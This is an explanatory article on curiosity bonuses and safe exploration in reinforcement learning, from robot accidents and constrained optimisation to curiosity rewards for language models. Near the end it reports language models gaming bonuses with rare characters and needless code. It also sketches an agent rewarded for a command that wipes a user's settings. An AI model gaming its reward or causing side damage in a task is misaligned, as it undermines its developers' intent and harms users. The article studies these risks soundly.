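Forbes and colleagues cite "dancing with skulls" as one way curiosity can distort a policy, but they compare methods by game score, not by how often agents take risks or die. If an agent dances after collecting the game rewards within its reach, it risks little or no task reward, so it still satisfies EIPO's condition. ADOPS doesn't cut the bonus either, because the dance is no worse for the task than anything else the agent could do.

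The same gap exists at the start of training. Before the robot finds the dock, every action has a task value of zero, so neither method reduces the bonus for falling down the stairwell. PBIM and GRM do slightly better in this case because they give no bonus on the last step of an episode, so a fall that ends the episode earns none. But if the robot knocks over a shelf and carries on, it still receives the bonus immediately, and they subtract it only later, when the shelf is already broken.

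A perfect guarantee about the final policy would not protect the shelf either if the task reward doesn't include the shelf. Suppose the robot can reach the dock in 10 steps by knocking over the shelf or in 11 by going around it. The first route is worth about 0.914 and the second about 0.904, so a method that preserves the best policy for the task also preserves the choice to knock over the shelf.

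If both routes took 10 steps, potential-based shaping would leave them equally good. EIPO would favour the one with the larger bonus, because it maximises the bonus among policies that do equally well at the task. The route through the shelf could have the larger bonus while the crash remained surprising.

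## Can penalties or constraints keep a curious agent out of harm?

Penalties and constraints can steer a trained agent away from many accidents, even if it still earns a curiosity bonus. They protect it much less while it is learning, because they usually take effect only after something has gone wrong. To avoid the first accident, the agent needs prior knowledge of the danger, which a designer can supply as a backup policy or as labels from a person who recognises hazards.

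### What a penalty of 1 deters

The simplest method is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the robot has an accident. The table below takes four moves from the stairwell and shelf examples, with non-episodic returns, and subtracts the penalty multiplied by the chance of an accident:

| Move | Chance of accident | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning back | 0% | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
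| First fall down the stairs | 100% | 0.698 | −0.302 | −2.302 |
| Knocking over the shelf | 100% | 0.896 | −0.104 | −2.104 |
| Balancing on the edge | 10% | 0.676 | 0.576 | 0.376 |

A penalty of 1 is enough to stop the robot from throwing itself down the stairs or into the shelf, but not from balancing on the edge, because there the robot is penalized only one time in ten. Turning back becomes the better move only when the penalty exceeds 2.3.

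A collision can also give the robot access to further bonuses. Suppose the shelf blocks a passage to an unexplored wing of the maze, where the robot can expect future bonuses worth 2 instead of 0.4. Knocking the shelf over is then worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 1.48, and the penalty would have to exceed about 2.03 to deter the robot. The designer rarely knows how much bonus is available behind an obstacle, and the amount changes as the forward model learns.

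Setting a very large penalty to be safe can stop a robot from learning to avoid collisions. Suppose the only way into the new wing is a narrow doorway, and an unpractised robot clips the frame on one attempt in four. With a penalty of 1, going through is worth 1.98 − 0.25 = 1.73. With a penalty of 10, it is worth 1.98 − 2.5 = −0.52, so the robot stays away and never gets the practice that would make it clip the frame less often. The robot hand in the experiment by Huang and colleagues learned to touch nothing for the same reason.

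A curiosity bonus can counter such excessive caution. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) reports that a walking policy trained without random network distillation (RND) barely lifted its feet, apparently to avoid any risk of falling, even though the reward function encouraged higher steps. The researchers therefore added an RND bonus for unfamiliar combinations of foot position and ground height.

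### The first accident comes before the lesson

The penalties in the table affect the robot's choices only after its value function has learned to predict them. Before its first fall, the robot has no data linking the edge of the stairwell to a loss. PPO makes falls less likely only after the robot has fallen and lost a point, which is soon enough in a simulator but may be too late for a real machine.

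García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, make this same objection to random exploration in general, since an agent without prior knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. They tested an earlier method that estimates the probability of ending in failure and subtracts it from the value of each state. In a simulated helicopter task, the method needed about 3,000 episodes to learn where the risk lay, and crashes became considerably rarer only after that. In a business simulation, the company went bankrupt too rarely for the method to learn the risk at all.

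A curiosity bonus could shorten the period before a penalty starts to work, or make that period more harmful. The bonus leads the agent to hazards sooner, so the penalty takes effect sooner. But the bonus for an accident is also largest while accidents are new.

### Setting a limit and letting training find the price

With a fixed penalty, the designer sets how much each accident reduces the reward, but only finds out afterwards how many accidents result. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot policies that combine vision and language, rejects this approach because a fixed penalty doesn't set a safety boundary, so training can keep favouring behaviour that earns a high reward but exceeds the limit on unsafe behaviour.

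A *constrained Markov decision process* reverses the choice. The designer picks the acceptable amount of harm, and training finds the price that keeps the agent within it. In addition to its reward, the environment reports a *cost* at each step, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. For a curious agent, the problem becomes:

maximise expected (task reward + η × curiosity bonus), while expected cost ≤ d

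Here d is the limit and both expectations cover a whole episode, usually with discounting. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to solve problems of this kind. It replaces the limit with a number λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and looks for the balance point of:

minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over policies: expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

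If the policy's cost is above the limit, a larger λ makes the expression smaller, so λ grows. If the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks until it reaches zero. In practice, the program alternates between training the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

reward for the policy = task reward + η × curiosity bonus − λ × cost

λ ← λ + step size × (measured average cost − d), but never below 0

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. A high final value means the agent must give up a lot of reward to stay within the limit.

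Suppose the designer allows the robot an average of 0.5 collisions per episode, starts with λ = 0.2 and uses a step size of 0.3. At that price, knocking over the original shelf is worth 0.896 − 0.2 = 0.696, so the robot keeps doing it. In the first batch of episodes, it averages 1.5 collisions, and the update gives:

λ = 0.2 + 0.3 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.50

The crash is now worth 0.396, less than the 0.446 for turning back. The robot learns to leave the shelf alone, and in the second batch it averages 0.2 collisions:

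λ = 0.50 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41

| | λ | Knocking over the shelf | Turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.696 | 0.446 |
| After the first update | 0.50 | 0.396 | 0.446 |
| After the second update | 0.41 | 0.486 | 0.446 |

After the second update lowers the penalty, crashing is the better move again unless the bonus for a crash has faded in the meantime. If the bonus is still large, collisions increase, the penalty rises with them, and the cycle repeats.

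Agents without a curiosity bonus show the same swings. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, compares several ways to limit cost. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) stayed close to the limit with some fluctuation, but often earned less reward than other methods. PPO with costs as negative rewards occasionally did well, and in one task it matched the reward of unconstrained PPO at a lower cost, but it had no guarantee of staying within the limit. On most tasks at the second level of difficulty, only PPO-Lagrangian consistently kept its cost near the limit.

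### Why the cost needs its own account

Suppose a robot earns a curiosity bonus of 10 points in one episode but loses 0.5 points for each of ten collisions. In another episode, it earns 5 points and hits nothing. Both episodes total 5 points, so a program that records only the total cannot distinguish them. A separate count of collisions does distinguish them, and the multiplier is adjusted using that count, regardless of how much the robot discovered.

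The separation also suits a bonus that changes during training. Every collision adds 1 to the cost, but the bonus for it shrinks as the forward model improves. A fixed penalty has to work throughout training, whereas λ can change. It may have to be high early on to outweigh the bonus for new crashes. Once crashes are familiar, λ can come down, and the robot avoids doorways less.

Programs often separate reward and cost further. The method in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) trains one value network for reward and another for cost, and uses the cost network to decide whether to raise or lower the multiplier. *SafeDojo* normalises reward advantages and cost advantages separately before combining them. If the reward included a curiosity bonus, this normalisation would keep the multiplier's meaning stable. A multiplier of 1 would give a typical difference in cost the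 same weight as a typical difference in reward, whatever the current size of the bonus.

### Accidents within the limit

The limit applies to an average, so a robot can stay within it and still have accidents. A limit of 0.5 collisions per episode allows one collision in every other episode, or 50 collisions in one episode out of a hundred. Even a limit of 0.01 falls per episode allows 100 falls in 10,000 episodes of training.

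Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, acknowledge that a limit applied over a whole episode permits a few unsafe actions in each one. They add that a widely used Lagrangian method finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then. In the worked example, the robot was over its limit throughout the first batch, and the program reacted only afterwards.

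Setting the limit to zero means λ can never come down, because the measured cost can never fall below zero. Every accident during training raises λ permanently, even if it was caused only by clumsiness. After enough accidents, the robot may do best by standing still.

*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) instead gives the agent an extra safety budget early in training and gradually withdraws it. It argues that strict constraints at that stage harm exploration and can trap the policy in a poor solution. The extra budget may well produce a better final policy, but it allows the most accidents when the agent has learned least, which makes sense only if those accidents happen in a simulator.

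### Curiosity under a cost limit

OpenAI built Safety Gym to measure whether agents respect safety constraints both during and after learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023) describes its tasks, in which a simulated point, car or four-legged robot moves among hazards and fragile vases to reach a goal, press a button or push an object. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, compares algorithms on 40 navigation tasks and six tasks with velocity limits. It divides each agent's cost by the permitted amount, so a result above 1 means the agent exceeded that amount.

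Researchers have combined exploration bonuses with cost limits in two different ways. Yang and colleagues let the accidents happen in a controlled environment. They first train an agent with no task, called the *guide*. It receives a reward for moving to states far from its current one, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps its expected cost under a limit. The researchers added this reward because an agent that only varies its actions may still explore very little. However, the formula doesn't account for earlier visits, so a robot that ran in wide circles would receive as much reward as one that entered new rooms.

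The guide then collects the first experience in the real task, and a second agent, the *student*, learns from it. The student imitates the guide as long as its own behaviour is unreliable, and the guide's influence fades as training progresses. Yang and colleagues report that students solved their tasks faster than agents that learned from scratch, without violating the safety limit in the target task. They prove that a guide that is safe in the first environment stays safe in the second, provided that three things hold:

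- Both environments offer the same actions.
- The guide's simplified view of the state keeps everything that affects future cost.
- The limit in the second environment is no stricter than in the first.

A robot that trained in a simulator without loose cables would fail the second condition in a building that has them.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is designed to keep the agent safe from the first episode. The agent learns a model of its environment that also estimates its own uncertainty, and that uncertainty is the exploration bonus. But the agent may choose only among policies that look safe under the most pessimistic model that fits the data.

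For example, suppose three models fit the robot's experience so far and the limit is 0.5 collisions per episode. For a route past the stairwell, they predict 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 collisions. The average is 0.33, but the robot may not take the route, because the worst prediction is over the limit. For a route along the corridor, they predict 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the robot may explore there. If the data from the corridor rule out the third model, the worst prediction for the stairwell route falls to 0.3 and the route becomes available. (The full method also takes into account how much a new policy differs from ones already known to be safe.)

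In the comparison of noise-resistant methods, disagreement between models gave the robot a bonus for approaching the cliff. ActSafe also uses that disagreement to keep the robot away from the cliff until it has learned enough from safer places. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops collecting the bonus and maximises the task reward.

As and colleagues prove that an idealised version stays within its limit throughout learning, with high probability, and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The proof requires a safe policy to start from, a known cost function and sufficiently smooth dynamics. The limit is an average over an episode, so the guarantee does not rule out individual accidents unless the limit is zero. For a practical version that learns from images, they report significantly fewer violations on Safety Gym and another benchmark, but they do not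 report eliminating them.

A third study used novelty as a cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) is mainly about adding danger scores from an AI model to PPO-Lagrangian, but in one variant the researchers replaced those scores with RND novelty on a task called FormulaOne. They converted a novelty score z into a cost between 0 and 1:

novelty cost = 1 − e^(−max(z, 0))

At the end of training, every run with the novelty cost was over the limit at both levels of difficulty. The novelty cost stayed small throughout and changed the effective limit by at most 0.0049 units, so it can hardly have influenced the agent. The researchers warn that the runs were not a matched comparison, and they did not measure whether novel steps were the costly ones. A novelty cost would probably also shrink as a hazard became familiar, even if the hazard stayed just as dangerous. For example, a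 robot that had passed a stairwell a thousand times would incur little novelty cost there, though it could still fall.

Novelty may work better as a warning than as a reward when the danger comes from unfamiliar situations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to a program that picks the best of several answers from a language model. The method lowers an answer's score when its prediction error is high, to keep the program from choosing a strange answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring. The paper reports that this can be effective for language models, but notes that researchers still dispute how well prediction error detects unfamiliar inputs.

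None of these methods combines ICM with PPO under a cost limit, so they support the general approach but don't show how ICM would behave.

### A memory for disasters

Penalties can also stop working after the agent has learned to avoid an accident. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action and learn from a store of recent experience. As a DQN gets better at avoiding disasters, examples of them drop out of its store. The network then gradually forgets them, and its policy can drift back towards the same mistake. Even a large penalty does not help once the agent no longer trains on any example of it. PPO discards its data even sooner, so it may have a similar problem.

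They demonstrated this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and can step left or right. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher earns more, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to climb to a safe height and stay there. The DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it ended up always moving right, and it kept dying periodically.

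Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within the next k steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program stores the k states before it in a danger memory, and it stores earlier states in a safe memory. The fear network always trains on equal numbers from both, so it does not forget rare disasters. The target for the value of an action then becomes:

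reward + value of the best next action − λ × F(next state)

In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, some agents needed more than five steps' warning to recover, so the researchers used 20.

In the Atari game *Asteroids*, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives than agents without it. In *Seaquest*, they also earned more but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the method lowers the average reward by at most λ times the share of time that the best policy spends in the danger zone, so the loss is small if that policy rarely enters it. With λ = 0.5 and a share of 1%, the average reward falls by at most 0.005 per step.

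These agents explored by occasionally acting at random and had no curiosity bonus. If the robot earned a bonus of 0.3 for standing at the edge of the stairwell, a fear penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 would not keep it away, so the designer would still have to balance the bonus against the penalty. The fear network also needs catastrophes to learn from, so it can stop the robot from repeating a fall but has no examples of a kind of accident the robot has never had.

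### Handing control to a backup policy

ICM rewards the robot for entering unfamiliar states. In García and Fernández's method, by contrast, an agent in an unfamiliar state hands control to a policy that the designer already trusts.

The designer first provides this backup policy, which should be safe but need not perform well. The agent copies it by storing pairs of states and actions. A new state counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored one. In known states, the agent repeats the stored action with a small random change, and it keeps changes that lead to better results. In unknown states, the backup policy takes over and leads the agent back to known ones.

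In one test, the agent had to park a simulated car without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The size of the random changes determined how much risk it took. With a standard deviation of 0.0009, it had no collisions in 500 attempts and improved slightly on the backup policy. With 0.09, it earned the highest total reward and found a shorter route past the obstacle, but it averaged 78.8 collisions, or about one in every six attempts. With 0.9, it collided more and earned less. A backup policy therefore lets the designer choose a setting where accidents are rare, although the trade-off between safety and learning remains.

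A stored policy's safety also depends on the conditions in which the designer tested it. When García and Fernández made the car's steering noisier, a stored policy that had parked without failures repeatedly hit the wall, even though the agent made no exploratory changes.

For a curious robot, the backup would have to take over while the robot could still recover. If the first unfamiliar state is the one just past the edge of the stairwell, no policy can help. The two rules would also conflict, because ICM would keep drawing the robot towards the boundary and the backup would keep turning it back. As and colleagues make the related point that filters that replace an agent's unsafe actions can keep it safe, but its exploration can become arbitrarily bad.

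### Asking about hazards in advance

A person doesn't have to watch a robot fall down the stairs to know that it would be bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use such knowledge before the agent starts its task. Their method, called ReQueST, has three stages:

1. The program learns a model of the environment from existing data, such as random behaviour or safe demonstrations.
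2. It uses the model to imagine behaviour, and a person labels each imagined step as good, unsafe or neutral. A set of networks learns to predict the labels.
3. The agent plans its actions using the predicted labels as its reward.

The program searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour: those the label networks disagree about, those they rate very highly, those they rate very badly, and those unlike anything the person has labelled before. The first and last searches resemble curiosity bonuses, but the agent can seek out uncertainty and novelty without breaking anything because the behaviour is only imagined.

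The researchers tested this in a two-dimensional space with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. During training, agents started near the goal, so they rarely came across the trap. In the test, they started near the trap. Agents that had learned from labels on their real experience recognised none of the unsafe states and ended up in the trap in 75% of attempts. The ReQueST agent recognised all of the unsafe states and never entered one.

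The comparison favoured ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues had placed the trap where only a method that uses imagined scenes was likely to find it. The users were also programs that always gave the correct label, whereas real people make mistakes and may find some imagined scenes hard to judge. The first stage can also be dangerous, because random behaviour in the real environment may lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that the same model can serve many later tasks, so the first stage need not be repeated for each one, and that the model could instead learn from records of past failures.

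### What a guarantee of learning everything would cost

With all these methods, the agent may miss something good because it stays away from danger. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent in a sufficiently dangerous world cannot stay safe without this sacrifice.

Under their theorem, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, unless some course of action leads to near-perfect rewards for ever. To state the optimality guarantee formally, let V be the value of the agent's policy, given everything that has happened so far, and V* the value of the best possible policy from the same point. The strong form requires that, in every environment that a computer could simulate:

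V* − V → 0 with probability 1

The weak form requires only the average of this gap over time to approach zero, and the theorem's conclusion is then slightly weaker. A *dangerous environment* is one in which it is repeatedly possible for the agent to be destroyed.

The proof begins by showing that the agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose the robot pulls a lever ten times without benefit and then never pulls it again. In one possible world consistent with the robot's experience, an eleventh pull would bring perfect rewards forever. The robot would permanently fall short of the best policy in that world. The guarantee covers every possible world, so the robot must pull the lever again. The same reasoning applies after any number of pulls, and to any sequence of actions.

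If one of those sequences has at least an ε chance of destroying the robot on each attempt, the robot's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

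An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first and may switch to giving 1 at some unknown time, or never. The agent starts out assigning a 50% probability to "never". Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile because it has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to "never" rises to 102/103, about 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent sensibly stops exploring, though it may be missing a better reward.

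ICM agents are closer to this second kind. Their bonus for an action fades as the forward model learns the result, and nothing in the formula requires them to keep returning to it forever. The theorem therefore does not cover them. Even for the agents it does cover, it sets no time limit, so destruction might come after a thousand steps or long after any real machine would have worn out. ICM agents are not necessarily safe, however, since a single fall can be enough to destroy them. PPO's random choice of actions also carries a risk, with or without curiosity. A policy with a 0.01% chance of stepping off the edge on each visit has a 63% chance of falling within 10,000 visits.

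Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a trusted mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the next actions while it watches what happens. The rest of the time, it does what it currently believes to be best. They prove that the chance of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls to zero over time, and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

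Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor had access to the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in only 6.7% of steps. Deferring to the mentor makes Mentee's exploration as safe as the mentor's own behaviour, but Mentee can still enter a trap on one of its own steps if it wrongly predicts that the cell is safe.

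## Where are curiosity bonuses used now, and does the risk reach beyond games?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used curiosity bonuses to train robot arms, walking robots and language models. None of this work reports measured harm from such a bonus outside a simulator. That is weak reassurance, because the published results are mostly success rates and test scores, which would not reveal damage. The risk depends largely on what an agent can change while it explores. An agent with access to live software can make irreversible changes, while a wrong answer to a maths problem does no damage.

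### Robots that explore before they are let out

*Learning to See through Action* (2026) trains robot arms, including one with a human-like hand, to learn from a camera by moving. The simplest version rewards an arm for errors in a model's reconstruction of the camera image. Another version adds a reward for the errors of a world model, which predicts what the arm's actions will do. In a test of 10 million steps, the arm with the human-like hand reached a lower image error, and did so sooner, with the extra reward. The experiments ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a jammed finger requires only a reset.

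Curiosity bonuses are used to train robots that walk in the real world. *Think on your feet* (2025) describes a robot that switches between human-like gaits on command. During training, a network turns each state into a string of ones and zeros, and the robot earns a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times that string has come up. Only part of the training system runs on the real robot. A finished policy needs no reward to act, so the robot can walk without a bonus for unfamiliar movements.

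A designer can also restrict what counts as new. The bonus in *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* covers only foot positions and ground height, so the robot gets no extra reward for flailing its arms in a new way. Rewarded movements can still be unsafe, since an unfamiliar foot position may trip the robot.

Curiosity can also shorten training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots without a curiosity bonus reached an 80.8% success rate but needed twice as much training as robots with the full bonus. Shorter training gives a robot fewer chances to break something, as long as the bonus doesn't make each hour more dangerous.

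Simulation protects a robot only from hazards the simulator contains, and a policy can still fail on a floor that nobody modelled. A designer training a robot on hardware would also want to limit its force, speed and workspace. The impact penalty that Huang and colleagues gave their robot hand is closer to such a limit because it applies to the contact itself.

### Rewarding a language model for surprising itself

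A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. Developers often train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions. The reward is sparse, like the charging dock's, because the model may write hundreds of tokens before the program checks its answer.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count bonus. They turned each solution into a short binary code and rewarded rare codes, much as the walking robot's designers did. Most solutions got the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts were little help in identifying new arguments.

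They then used the model's surprise at its own answer. For an answer of T tokens:

bonus = −(1/T) × sum of ln(probability the model gave each token)

If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.105, and if it gave every token 0.7, the bonus is 0.357. Dividing by T keeps an answer from earning a larger bonus just for being long. The bonus is the logarithm of perplexity. Unlike ICM's bonus, it doesn't involve predicting what an environment will do next.

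The bonus enters the reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, under a cap:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1, so with a weight ω of 1, the model can gain at most 0.333 from surprise. An answer reaches that limit once its typical token has a probability below about 0.72, and less probable text does not increase the bonus further.

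The main experiment used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a relative of PPO that needs no value function. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program compares them:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipped objective. Suppose a group has four answers, with token probabilities of 0.9 in the familiar ones and 0.7 in the unfamiliar ones:

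| Answer | Total reward | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 1.105 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Correct, unfamiliar | 1.333 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Wrong, familiar | −0.895 | −1 | −1.11 |
| Wrong, unfamiliar | −0.667 | −1 | −0.88 |

The bonus gives the most encouragement to an unusual solution that works, and the most discouragement to a confident mistake.

Dai and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of maths problems. The average score was 48.2 with GRPO alone and 50.6 with the bonus added. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 23.3%, which is less than one extra problem out of 30. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of 6.6 points, although the paper's text gives it as about 8. The tables don't report how much results varied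 between training runs, so differences this small may be partly due to chance.

The gain also depended on removing the bonus later in training. When the bonus's weight stayed constant, the average was 48.2, the same as without any bonus, and the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating. Keeping the weight high at first and then cutting it abruptly worked better than lowering it gradually.

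The bonus also had the side effect of keeping the model's confidence a useful sign of whether an answer was correct. Under plain GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### When every answer is wrong

The cap keeps a wrong answer's total reward below zero, but GRPO then subtracts the group average. Suppose all four answers are wrong, two of them familiar and two unfamiliar. Each familiar answer has a total reward of −0.895 and each unfamiliar one −0.667, so the average is −0.781. Subtracting that average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the familiar answers an advantage of −1 and the unfamiliar ones an advantage of +1. Without the bonus, all four would have an advantage of zero.

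By this formula, training strengthens a strange wrong answer as much as it would normally strengthen a correct one. That may help a model abandon an approach that keeps failing, but it can also teach the model to write strangely.

Dai and colleagues avoid this in a second method, built on PPO. They train several value heads on different samples of the data and use the disagreement between the heads as the bonus. They add the bonus directly to the advantage, capped at a third of the advantage's size. With a weight of 1, an advantage of −0.6 can rise to at most −0.4, so it stays negative. The average score was 46.5 for PPO alone, 46.6 with two heads and 48.6 with sixteen.

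### Rare characters and needless code

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to counting with a method called MERCI. Each time the model passes through a state, the program tosses a set of simulated coins, with heads as 1 and tails as −1. A network is trained to predict the tosses for that state. Because they are random, its best prediction is their average, and the square of an average of n tosses is 1/n in expectation. The size of the network's output therefore estimates how often similar states have occurred.

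Zhang and colleagues point out that text has no outside source of randomness, because once the model has chosen a token, the next state is the old text with that token added. Nothing in the environment acts like the noisy television in the maze, but the model can produce noise itself. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would earn an average perplexity bonus of about 11.5 before the cap, and practice would never reduce it.

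MERCI's counting network also gave high values to Python code and its supposed output, even though the model had no tools for running code. The researchers added a filter that removes the bonus from such code, from meaningless repetition, and from rare characters "generated solely to chase the bonus". Without this filter, the bonus lowered average accuracy on six maths benchmarks to 38.9%, from 40.5% for GRPO with no bonus. With all the filters, accuracy was 42.2%.

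MERCI limits its bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantage. An advantage of 1 can rise to at most 1.5, and an advantage of −1 to at most −0.5. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the bonus adds nothing. This prevents the model from learning strange mistakes, but it also gives the model no guidance on problems it has never solved.

Other methods make similar compromises. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers and caps it at 20% of the maximum reward. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between numerical summaries of the sentences, which requires no extra training. CD-RLHF is the closest to ICM. It bases its bonus on a forward model's error, but applies it only to tokens outside the language model's most likely choices.

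*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey that covers CD-RLHF, CDE and MERCI, warns that a model can raise its score on token-level bonuses by writing incoherently. It also reports that nobody has compared these methods on a shared benchmark. For now, there is good reason to think a bounded bonus can help with maths, but little basis for choosing one bonus over another.

### Curious behaviour without a curiosity bonus

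Some studies use "curiosity" to describe an agent's behaviour, regardless of what its training rewarded. *Lomekwi* (2026) puts language models in a game where they can open a vault by slow, repetitive work or look for a recipe for a tool that does it faster. Some models use all their allotted actions on the slow work while others look for the recipe, but this difference does not show what caused the behaviour.

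*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), which tests whether agents use helpful things they come across, shows that this behaviour can easily change even when the reward does not. Giving one trained model an extra editing tool, without changing its training, reduced how often it used such things by 13.7% to 48.3%. Instructions to explore before acting slightly improved task performance. Exploration can also be built into the way a program picks answers. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) did this at the time of answering and improved on random sampling for most combinations of model and task.

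In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that predict how their environment will respond, learn from the result, choose actions based on what they expect to learn, and keep what they learn. They exclude *CDE* because its bonus scores the model's own text rather than the environment's response. Their definition is stricter than most researchers', but it identifies a real difference in agents' incentives.

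They also propose a test that would help show whether a curiosity signal is responsible for an agent's behavior. The agent chooses between two actions that are equally good for its task, one of which is more informative. If it prefers the informative one, researchers remove the curiosity signal and see whether the preference disappears. Without a test like this or a record of the agent's training reward, nobody can conclude that a curiosity bonus led it to enter a system it had no reason to enter, even if the behavior looks curious. The cause could as easily be the instructions, the task reward or habits from earlier training.

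### Who pays for a mistake?

The same bonus carries different risks in different settings:

| Setting | What counts as new | Can a mistake be undone? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a simulator | An unfamiliar movement or image | Yes, with a reset | The developer, in computing time |
| Robot on hardware | The same, plus whatever the simulator left out | Often not | The owner and people nearby |
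| Text answer scored offline | Unlikely words or a rare line of argument | Yes, by discarding the answer | The developer, and later users if odd habits remain |
| Agent with live tools | Unlikely commands, or unfamiliar responses from files and websites | Not always, as with a sent message | Users and outsiders |

The language-model results above belong to the third row. During training, a program only scores each answer, so these results are poor evidence about the fourth row, where the text can be a command that another system carries out.

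Suppose an agent can finish a job with a familiar command or with an unfamiliar one that also wipes a user's settings. If the reward checks only whether the job is done, both commands earn 1. Under the formula in *CDE*, a curiosity bonus can raise the reward for the unfamiliar command to 1.333. The cap works as intended, limiting the bonus to a third of the task reward, but the harmful command still earns more because the reward subtracts nothing for the damage. The robot that knocked over a shelf on its way to the dock had the same incentive.

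Making agents curious in the stricter sense could bring this risk closer to ICM's. An agent rewarded for learning how its environment responds has a reason to try commands with unknown effects, and a command that breaks something may be highly informative. Amayuelas and colleagues describe three systems that already use such rewards. One of them, AutoDiscovery, rewards a search for experiments whose results change a language model's beliefs, but it works on datasets supplied by people, where a failed analysis need not alter the data. Amayuelas and colleagues think it is still an open problem how to weigh such a reward against a user's request in an agent that acts through open-ended language and tools.

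Such an agent could explore in a disposable copy of the software, much as a robot can explore in a simulator. It could delete files and send messages there, and the developer could restore everything afterwards, as long as the copy had no working connection to outside systems.
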